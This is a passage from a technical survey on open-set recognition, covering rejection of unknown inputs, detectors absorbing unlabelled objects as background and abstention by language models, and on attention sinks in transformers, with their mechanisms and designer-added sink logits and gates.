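The setting $\xi$ is the minimum activation vector length for known examples, and $\lambda$ controls how much length matters. Unfamiliar inputs now belong in the middle, between the known classes, instead of in a region off to one side. An unfamiliar input with a long activation vector still gets a confident label, so the method depends on the earlier layers keeping such vectors short. They did so in the digit experiment, which used letters as negatives and Devanagari characters as unknowns. With the Objectosphere loss, the average length was 77 for digits and 2 for Devanagari characters, compared with 95 and 32 with ordinary training.

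A second experiment used a larger network and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 served as negatives and the other half as unknowns. The experiment also tested the network on photographs of house numbers. The table shows the percentage of known images classified correctly when the threshold lets 1% of unknowns through.

| Training | Devanagari | House numbers | Unseen CIFAR-100 categories |
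|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Extra class | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.6 | 50.7 | 36.0 |

The extra class helped a lot on Devanagari, but both new losses did much better. The differences were much smaller on photographs, and on house numbers the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than training without negatives. Multiplying the Objectosphere network's probabilities by the length of the activation vector raised its two photograph results to 54.5% and 43.3%.

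The choice of negatives also mattered. Training with letters as negatives helped keep the digit network from mistaking photographs for digits, but training with photographs didn't help with letters. Negatives that look nothing like the known classes are too easy to distinguish from them, so the network learns little about the boundaries of those classes.

### Seen and unseen negatives

A follow-up on ImageNet, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024), separated rejecting new pictures of the training negatives from rejecting classes the network has never seen, which are easy to confuse. Its tasks varied in difficulty. In the task where rejection was easy, the known classes were dog breeds, the negatives were other four-legged animals, and the unseen classes included vehicles and food. In the hard task, all three groups came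 from the same broad categories. The figures are percentages of known images classified correctly at a threshold that accepts 10% of the images from outside the known classes.

| Task | Outsiders in the test | Known classes only | Extra class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Classes used as negatives | 44.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |
| Easy | Unseen classes | 55.0 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| Hard | Classes used as negatives | 43.3 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
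| Hard | Unseen classes | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

The extra class gained 12 to 18 points against classes it had trained on but at most one point against unseen classes, except with a stricter threshold on the easy task, where it gained about five. An evaluation that draws its test outsiders from the same classes as the training negatives would therefore make this design look far better than it is.

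Bisgin and colleagues found that the extra class was almost never the best option. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because they gave the negatives less weight when training the extra class than when training with the Entropic Open-Set loss. On the easy task, combining that loss with OpenMax worked well. On the hard task, they concluded that none of the methods offered a reasonable improvement over a plain threshold on softmax.

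The output of an extra class is also hard to interpret. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that it mixes two quantities, the chance that the input resembles the training data and the chances of the individual classes if it does. A simple two-way classifier for "inside or outside the training data" did well when it shared its layers with the main classifier. Zhu and colleagues note that methods that train against outliers, such as Outlier Exposure, often make it harder to spot ordinary mistakes on known classes, which Chow's rule was designed to handle.

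### Confident mistakes on near neighbours

Unknowns that resemble a known class are the hardest to reject, and an average over all unknowns can hide how badly a system handles them. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured them separately. They took the unknown images to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence and counted what fraction the system accepted as known:

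$$\text{HC-FKAR}=\frac{\text{accepted unknowns with confidence}\ge0.9}{\text{all unknowns with confidence}\ge0.9}$$

On photographs of 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, a confidence threshold accepted 16.3% of all the photographs of unknown species, but 44.2% of those the classifier was confident about. These confident errors are the dangerous ones in a system that sends only low-confidence cases to a human, because nobody reviews them.

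Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, an older image encoder, with the much stronger DINOv2 in a test on photographs of aircraft variants. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%, but HC-FKAR got worse, rising from 48.4% to 86.9%. They explain that stronger encoders make a classifier more competent and more confident, while softmax still only compares the known classes with one another.

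Part of that increase may come from the threshold. For a plain threshold, HC-FKAR depends on how far above 90% the threshold lies, and this comparison didn't match how many known aircraft the two systems rejected. When Chen and colleagues tightened the DINOv2 system's threshold until it rejected 69.8% of known aircraft instead of 47.5%, HC-FKAR fell to 32.6%. The stronger encoder still clearly left a serious problem in place.

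Their own method checks whether the predicted class fits the image by comparing the image with that class's training examples and with competing classes. It also measures how much of the image's activation vector lies outside the range typical of known images. At the same 69.8% rejection rate, HC-FKAR dropped to 7.1%. That is a big improvement, but a system that rejects seven in ten aircraft it should recognise isn't much use for identifying them. The method also can't distinguish unknowns from a known class when their activations fully overlap with that class. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports a similar limit for a method that measures uncertainty by slightly perturbing the model's parameters.

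### Unlabelled objects as background

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them, but most of the boxes it considers contain nothing of interest. During training, it usually learns to call a box "background" if the box matches no labelled object. An unlabelled zebra in a street scene therefore becomes a training example of background. Joseph (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, describes such objects as "explicitly learned as background". Missing labels cause this over-absorption, and more training on the same labels reinforces it. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) explains that sparse labels also affect known classes, because an unlabelled car is treated as background too.

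*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, 2020) found that object detectors, too, often detect unknown objects as known ones with very high confidence, even though they are trained to reject everything outside the known classes.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, trained a detector on 20 known classes and examined how it labeled 15,704 test objects from other classes. With outputs for the known classes only, the detector placed a good box on 67.3% of these unknown objects and gave each of those a known label. For example, it labeled 66% of trucks as cars.

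They then added a "not known" output to cover both unknown objects and background. Nearly all of the wrong labels disappeared, but the detector found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It keeps 100 boxes per image, and background boxes ranked above those containing unknown objects. The median "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because an unknown object often looks a bit like a known class and a patch of sky does not. Reversing the ranking raised the share found to 37.6%, and using a separate score for how well a box fits any object raised it to 43.5%. The detector had already located these objects, but its catch-all output grouped them with background.

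*DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in three detectors that do have a separate "unknown" label. Fewer than 10% of the boxes with that label matched an annotated object from a class the detector had yet to learn, while 46–71% were background. Some of that "background" may be real objects outside the benchmark's list of classes, so the true error rate could be somewhat lower.

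For one of the detectors, Xiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to separate unknown objects from background. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the detector's own final score. The detector had computed the distinction but lost most of it in the last step. Their filter, which uses a separate image model, removed 45–66% of the false background detections, but it needs labelled examples of the future objects.

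Other remedies change what counts as background in training. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) pastes the labelled objects onto a background made from a small region of the same image, which is less likely to contain unlabelled objects. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) uses as background only regions identified as empty with high precision, and finds that this works better than ignoring the background altogether.

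### When the background changes meaning

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so any pixel outside the known classes must be labeled background. The meaning of "background" changes each time designers add classes, a problem known as background shift.

Suppose a model first learns "person" from images in which cars count as background. It then learns "car" from images in which only cars are labeled, so people count as background. If the model trains directly on these labels, it learns to classify people as background. Training it to match its earlier outputs helps it keep recognizing people but slows its learning of cars, because those outputs classify cars as background. Detectors face the same situation in the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues use, where only the new classes are labeled in each round.

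One repair changes how the loss treats the label. In the second round, "background" really means "anything except a car", so the loss can accept either the background or an old class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{background pixel}}=-\log\Big(p_{\text{background}}+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old classes}}p_k\Big)$$

If the model assigns a pixel on a person probabilities of 0.90 for person, 0.05 for background and 0.05 for car, the ordinary loss is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0, which strongly pushes the model towards forgetting the person class. The repaired loss is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05. This protects classes the model has already learned, but a bicycle in the same image still counts as background until someone labels it.

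### "I don't know" as an answer

A language model can decline to answer by saying "I don't know." Zhu and colleagues argue that a chatbot should do this when it doesn't know the answer, because incorrect information can cause serious mistakes in medicine and law. The reply acts as a reject class but has no output of its own, since the model produces it from the same vocabulary as any other reply.

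Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for declining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If a test treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer, $c=1$ and the threshold is zero, so guessing is never worse than declining. Training on such a score favours guessing even if the model estimates its own uncertainty well. If the penalty for declining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

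Developers can also train a model directly to say "I don't know" by pairing that reply with example questions. These questions play the same role as the negatives in an image classifier and may have the same weakness. A model that has learned to decline questions about obscure historical dates might still invent an answer about an obscure chemical. It might also start declining questions about dates it knows, which would be over-absorption. Testing for both errors requires kinds of questions that were not used in training, since Bisgin and colleagues' results show that a test on familiar negatives can overstate performance.

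## Attention sinks on the first token

Softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing, even when no token is relevant. In most language models, much of that weight goes to the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters (8B), 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

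Researchers named attention sinks in 2023 while investigating an engineering failure. To save memory and computation on very long texts, a model can store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that with a store of 1,024 tokens, perplexity reached 5,158, when a working model of that period would typically score below ten. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that also keeping the first four tokens in the store fixed the problem. Those tokens carried little meaning, but without them the attention weight they used to take had to go to other tokens.

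### How a sink forms

In most models, an attention sink starts with a few activations in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median activation was 0.2. The massive activations were in the same two coordinates for every text, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

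The first token gets its spike because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so it gets a weight of exactly one and the attention step reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that this multiplication turns the token's vector toward a particular direction $s$. An early MLP, the part of a layer that works on each position separately, then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. If $\tilde h$ is the MLP's input, a spike coordinate $k$ of its output is approximately

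$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the alignment with $s$ quadruples the output, and a token with almost no component along $s$ gets almost no spike. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every item in the vocabulary in first place, more than 98% produced a spike in each of seven models. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer creates the spike. Most later layers add far smaller values to those coordinates, so the spike stays in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels it.

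Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector at every position to a standard length:

$$\tilde h=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose the vector has $d=4{,}096$ entries, with spikes of 2,600 and −1,500 and other entries of about 0.2. Its length is about 3,000, so rescaling turns the spikes into 55 and −32 and an ordinary entry into 0.004. In a token without a spike, a typical entry is near 1 after rescaling. Rescaling therefore almost erases the differences between different first tokens, and every head receives nearly the same vector at that position.

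The first token's key is then nearly constant too. A head develops a sink if its queries lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. This requires enough dimensions to keep the first token's key apart from the ordinary ones. In 7B models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4% to 46% as the dimensions per head increased from 8 to 128.

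The first token's key attracts attention because of its direction, even though it is short. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Its sink keys were shorter than other keys but closely aligned with the queries. Setting the largest entry of each sink key to zero removed most of the sink, and accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54.1% to 48.6%.

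The sink's value vector is usually short, so a head that attends to the sink adds little to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues found that in the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B, the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

### Sinks without spikes

The spike clearly causes the sink in some models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, blocked the first layer's MLP from writing to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The spike didn't form, and the share of heads with a sink in the affected layers fell from at least 85% to zero.

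But a model trained without large spikes can still develop sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed how their 7B models rescale vectors and trained each version from scratch:

| Rescaling | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
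| Each entry separately, with a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The last version had the most sinks, although its largest activation was about 4% of the standard model's. Its attention still concentrated on the first token, through some mechanism that did not depend on a huge activation.

The order in which the spike and the sink appear also varies. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that the spike appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 formed at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, but by a strict criterion the spike appeared at layer 6 in both groups. The full spike therefore can't have caused the sink for at least the 10 prompts where the sink formed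 first.

### A circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to particular weights. This model adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$(W_Qx_i+b_Q)\cdot k_j=(W_Qx_i)\cdot k_j+b_Q\cdot k_j$$

The second term doesn't depend on $i$, so it gives position $j$ the same bonus for every query. The first position gets by far the largest bonus. GPT-2 marks positions with learned vectors, and the first-layer MLP turns the vector for position 1 into large values in three coordinates. The key matrix maps those coordinates to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

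To test this explanation, they changed the model while it was running and measured how much attention the first position still received from the second half of each text:

| Change | Attention left, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Remove the query bias | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 99.0% |
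| Erase the first token's own embedding | 99.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 50.3% |
| Zero the three matching parts of the key matrix | 65.2% |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrix | 100.0% |

The sink depends on position and hardly at all on which token comes first. Some of the attention to the first token remains after removing the query bias or the matching parts of the key matrix, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

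None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models without a query bias still have strong sinks, and that sinks also develop in models trained without MLPs or without position vectors. Removing a part from a trained GPT-2 breaks the circuit it learned, but a model trained without that part learns a different circuit that also produces a sink. A fix that removes the sink from one kind of model may therefore fail in another.

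### Tasks that require a sink

When different circuits keep producing the same pattern, they may share a cause. Softmax is the obvious candidate. Ran-Milo's proof shows that softmax is enough to force a sink when a model must average the earlier tokens at a trigger and output zero everywhere else.

A three-token example shows where a model without a sink fails. Suppose the sequences BOS, $z$, trigger and BOS, $z'$, trigger differ only in one coordinate of the middle token, and the model maps both $z$ and $z'$ to nearly zero. At the trigger, the correct outputs differ by $(z-z')/2$, but the model's outputs can differ only along the trigger's own value vector, which can't reproduce every difference between $z$ and $z'$. Ran-Milo notes that the argument covers any attention rule whose weights sum to more than some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises another token's weight.

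ReLU attention doesn't meet the first condition, because a head can give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo also trained softmax and ReLU models on the task. The one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the BOS token when there was no trigger. Replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink without reducing accuracy. Two-layer models with two heads per layer showed the same contrast.

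The proof doesn't rule out sinks in models without softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports sinks in Mamba, which has no softmax attention, using an adapted measure of how strongly each token influences later ones. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models, so whether Mamba has them may depend on how one defines a sink.

### Doing nothing

Accounts of what a sink does differ over which part of the head's output matters. If $S$ is the set of sink tokens, the weighted sum at position $i$ splits into two parts:

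$$r_i=\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\notin S}A_{ij}v_j$$

With one sink, at the first position, this becomes

$$r_i=a_i\,v_1+(1-a_i)\,m_i$$

where $a_i$ is the sink's weight, $v_1$ is its value vector and $m_i$ is ordinary attention over the remaining tokens.

The simplest account is that a sink lets a head do nothing. If $a_i$ is near one and $v_1$ is near zero, both parts of the head's output nearly vanish. The apostrophe head fits this account well. So does a head in Llama 2 7B, described by Ran-Milo from earlier work by Guo and colleagues, which attends according to content on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head an input-dependent gate that could reduce its output directly, most sinks disappeared.

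Yoo and colleagues object that heads with strong sinks are not always redundant. They removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured the effect on a test of audio and video hallucinations. Removing a head that gave 76% of its attention to the sink improved the score by 1.4%, but removing one that gave 78% lowered it by 3.9%. This result is a good reason not to delete heads merely because they attend to the sink. It doesn't refute the do-nothing account, though, because a head that is inactive on most tokens can still do something important on the rest.

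### Adding a constant

Another account is that $a_iv_1$ could act as a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the input is, because $v_1$ hardly changes from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the massive activations in Llama 2 7B have to vary. Setting four of them to zero in a single layer raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their average values left perplexity at 5.47, so the model evidently depends on these activations but not on their variation.

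That test doesn't show whether the vector $v_1$ matters, because removing the spike can also remove the sink and change where attention goes. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) tested this more directly in Llama 3.1 8B by leaving the spike in place and shrinking only the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the model uses what the sink adds, even though its value vector is already short.

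They interpret the sink as an active suppressor. On average, its value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which have a similarity of about +0.2 with one another. A head that gives a little attention to many irrelevant tokens therefore accumulates a drift in their shared direction, and the sink pulls the other way. The squared length of the head's weighted sum is

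$$\lVert r_i\rVert^2=a_i^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2+2a_i(1-a_i)\,v_1\cdot m_i+(1-a_i)^2\lVert m_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose $m_i$ has length 1, $v_1$ has length 0.2, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. (The similarity is more negative with an average of tokens than with a single token, because averaging cancels what the tokens don't share.) The sum is shortest at a sink weight of about 0.89, where its length is 0.16, and it rises to 0.20 at a weight of 1. If the two vectors were at right angles, the minimum would be 0.196 at a weight of 0.96, so most of the dip in this example occurs because the vectors point in partly opposite directions.

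Cunningham and Muça Cirone found such a minimum in a head of Llama 3.1 8B. A sink that only absorbed attention would not produce so strong a minimum. When they removed the sink's value vector, weak head outputs also shifted into the direction that ordinary tokens share. The rise in perplexity is weaker evidence, because shrinking $v_1$ removes both a useful constant and an opposing force. The two accounts are compatible, since a constant vector can suppress a drift that always points the same way.

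### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues focus on the factor $1-a_i$. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this mixing. The researchers bound one token's influence on another by a sum over all the paths between them, where each step to a different token multiplies a path's contribution by an attention weight. If every head gives 90% of its attention to the sink, two steps between ordinary tokens carry at most 1% of the original influence. The bound grows with depth and text length, so they predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

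Their results on the three Llama 3.1 models fit the prediction about size. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many more with longer texts. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The change altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the BOS token was left out.

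That last comparison is hard to interpret, because leaving out the BOS token can break a model. In the paper's small models trained with BOS always first, leaving it out removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A change might well spread further in a broken model, regardless of what the sink was for.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a different effect of text length. Their 7B models had sinks in 42% of heads when trained on at most 256 tokens, and 46% with up to 4,096. But when they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share fell to 13%, with no change in perplexity. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one. If long texts alone made sinks necessary, that model should have had many. Barbero and colleagues trained their small models much less, which might explain why short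 texts produced so few sinks there, but the two sets of results still suggest different effects of text length.

### What a fixed first token can carry

The remaining account is that sinks carry global information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes one version, in which the model temporarily stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that sinks encode structured, global information that affects the output.

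For a fixed BOS token in an ordinary language model, causal masking, the rule that each position sees only itself and earlier positions, puts a strict limit on this. Let $x_1^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at the first position after layer $\ell$. The starting vector $x_1^{(0)}$ is the same for every text, because it depends only on the BOS token and its position. In each layer, the first position gives itself an attention weight of one, and the MLP uses only the vector at that position. So

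$$x_1^{(\ell+1)}=F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where the function $F_\ell$ depends on the model's weights but not on any later token. If the vector is the same for every text after one layer, it is also the same after the next, and therefore after all of them. The keys and values at the first position are fixed too. The BOS token can't hold a summary of the text, because nothing in the text can reach it.

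Only the amount of attention it receives can vary. The sink's contribution at position $i$ in one head is

$$a_i\,W_Ov_1$$

which is a fixed vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the sink can contribute at most 1,024 such numbers to each token. Those numbers can still depend on the text, because $a_i$ comes from the query at position $i$ and the keys of all the tokens up to it. They also scale down the rest of each head's output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed this combination, with a spike that was the same for every prompt in a given model and sinks whose strength varied with the prompt.

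The same argument applies to any fixed opening. If every conversation starts with the same instructions, the vectors at those positions are the same each time. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks in DeepSeek-14B on the BOS token and on the next two tokens, which belong to the fixed chat template.

Some claims about global information are compatible with this limit. Yoo and colleagues call the sink's value a global signal, meaning a bias that many positions receive, not a summary of the input. They also relaxed the causal mask so that sink tokens could attend to later tokens. The sink tokens' head outputs hardly changed, and scores on two tests rose by only 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points in two models.

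### When the first token varies

Many models are trained or used without a fixed BOS token, so the first token can be any word. Its vectors then depend on that word, but still not on anything after it. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the choice of first token carries at most 17 bits of information. Rescaling also hides most of the difference between two first tokens once the spike has formed.

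How a model was trained affects where its attention sink can form. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with and without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and counted a head as having a sink if its attention to the first token passed a threshold of 30%. In the model trained without BOS, 65% of heads had a sink. In the model trained with BOS always in first place, 91% did, but this fell to 0.05% when the researchers left BOS out at test time. That model's sink depended on the BOS token, while the sink in the model trained without BOS formed on whatever token came first.

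### Sinks at later positions

The limit doesn't apply to a sink in the middle of a text, because that token can attend to everything before it. Some of these sinks are close copies of the first-token sink. In Llama 2 7B, they appear on the first full stop or line break, and in the larger Mixtral 8x7B they also appear on words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that delimiter tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through nearly the same steps as a first token. After the spike, the vectors of different sink tokens are almost identical, which leaves little room for information about the text but doesn't rule it out.

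Wong and colleagues found another kind of sink, which they call secondary sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, for example, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a reasoning trace behaved normally until layer 22, where an MLP turned their vectors toward the BOS token's vector and they began to attract attention. Secondary sinks lasted for between 2 and 22 layers. They appeared in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, their mathematical versions, Qwen3 and QwQ, but not in every model family tested.

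A secondary sink's token takes in information from the preceding text for many layers before the sink forms. Future sinks formed a separate cluster from other uninformative tokens by layer 19, three layers before they became sinks. Tokens with larger MLP output norms also tended to become stronger and longer-lasting sinks. The text can therefore affect which token becomes a sink, how strong the sink is and how long it lasts, whereas a fixed BOS token can vary only in how much attention it gets.

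Secondary sinks might make up for a weakening first-token sink, which was weakest in the middle layers, at about the depth where secondary sinks began. Secondary sinks were absent or very weak in small base models and became more prominent after training on large amounts of mathematics. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning, but the evidence is only correlational, and they leave open how the sinks affect the model's answers.

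### Models that see in both directions

In BERT, an older language model, attention heads often attend to two special tokens, one at the beginning of the text and one that separates passages, as Su and colleagues describe in their survey. BERT doesn't use causal masking, so even the first token can gather information from all the others.

Vision transformers also let every patch attend to every other patch, and the high-norm background patches that Darcet and colleagues studied held information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations in vision transformers act much like fixed biases, so some of what a high-norm patch contains may not describe the image.

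Vision-language models can contain both kinds of sink. Many use a bidirectional encoder for the image and a causal language model for the text. *BOS Summary* cites work that distinguishes between sinks passed on by the vision encoder and sinks that form inside the language model. A sink from the encoder can carry a summary of the scene into the language model, even if the language model can't add information from later text to it. A fixed BOS token placed before the image can't hold such a summary, because it can't attend to the image that follows it.

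## Sink parameters, gates and register tokens added by designers

If a model needs somewhere to put surplus attention, its designers can add a component for that purpose. OpenAI gave each attention head in its gpt-oss models a sink logit, other developers have tried learned biases and gates, and designers of vision transformers add register tokens. Some of these components almost completely replace the catch-all that a model would otherwise develop by accident, while others operate alongside it.

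### How a sink logit scales a head

Call the sink logit $\beta$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the score that the query at position $i$ gives the key at position $j$. The attention weights in gpt-oss are

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\beta}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

They add up to less than one, and the missing share belongs to the sink:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights on real tokens keep the same proportions as in ordinary softmax attention, but each is smaller by a factor of $1-a_i$. If ordinary attention would have returned the vector $m_i$, the head now returns

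$$r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j=(1-a_i)\,m_i$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* rewrites this factor as a gate:

$$1-a_i=\sigma(L_i-\beta),\qquad L_i=\log\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. When one score dominates, $L_i$ is close to that score. The gate is half open when $L_i=\beta$.

The same paper compares models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch with and without a sink logit. The sink logit raised the average over ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The average rose even though the coding benchmark score fell in the two larger models, from 11.0% to 5.5% and from 6.7% to 3.7%.

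### The first token remains a sink

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that gpt-oss 20B still forms attention sinks on the first token (BOS) despite its sink logit, particularly in the middle layers. The sinks strengthen and weaken from one layer to the next, probably because gpt-oss alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a nearby window, which usually excludes the BOS token.

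*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that a sink logit eliminates the first-token sink, and illustrates this with attention maps. It also acknowledges that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a sink logit too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted the heads in each layer that give the BOS token at least 30% of their attention. A sink in only some heads could therefore appear in their count but not in the attention maps.

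MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, tested a sink logit in June 2026 on a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active per token. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the sink logit absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads. In other heads it absorbed little, and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on texts from agent tasks didn't consistently improve. MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final design, citing these results along with the extra parameters and complexity.

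MiniMax also dropped a rule meant to accommodate the first-token sink. In its models, each position attends only to a few selected blocks of text, and early versions always included the first block. Without the rule, the selector learned to pick the first block anyway, and most scores hardly changed.

When both kinds of sink are present, an analyst has to count both to know how active a head is. If $S$ contains the sink logit and every token that absorbs attention while contributing almost nothing, the effective gate is

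$$1-\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}$$

Suppose the sink logit takes 50% of a head's attention weight and a first token with a near-zero value vector takes another 40%. Only about 10% of the weight then contributes much to the head's output, but someone who counted only the sink logit would estimate 50%.

### Why the sink logit may not be enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the gpt-oss models keep using the BOS token because a sink logit has no value vector and so can't add the constant bias that a first-token sink can.

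This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on whether models need the bias is mixed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking the sink's value vector in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity, which fits the hypothesis. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that setting the first token's value to zero causes a negligible loss in performance.

Another possible explanation is that the sink logit $\beta$ in the gate's formula is the same for every query and text length. As in the earlier worked example, a sink score of 4 takes most of the weight from five irrelevant tokens but very little from 1,000. To get the same effect on the longer text, the head would have to lower the score of every irrelevant token by about 5.3. A first-token sink's score depends on the current query, so a query late in the text can raise that one score instead.

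### Learned keys and values

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed a different addition in their work on massive activations. They trained each head with an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, which are the same for every text. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, write the result as

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

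where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The head treats $k'$ and $v'$ as belonging to one more token, so its output has the same form as with a first-token sink, with $v'$ in place of the first token's value vector.

Training can make $v'$ a useful constant or shrink it to zero. The pair can therefore do everything a fixed first token does for later positions without taking up a place in the text.

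Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues contrast key-value biases with the sink logit in gpt-oss, which has no value vector. However, the score of $k'$ also changes with the query, while a sink logit does not. So even if key-value biases remove the first-token sink where a sink logit fails, the value vector may not be the reason.

### Gates on the output

A gate lets a head reduce its output directly, without moving attention anywhere. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, placed one after the weighted sum:

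$$r_i'=g_i\odot r_i,\qquad g_i=\sigma(W_g\,x_i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream vector that the head also uses to compute its query. If the head isn't useful for the current token, the gate can close, and then it doesn't matter where the head attends.

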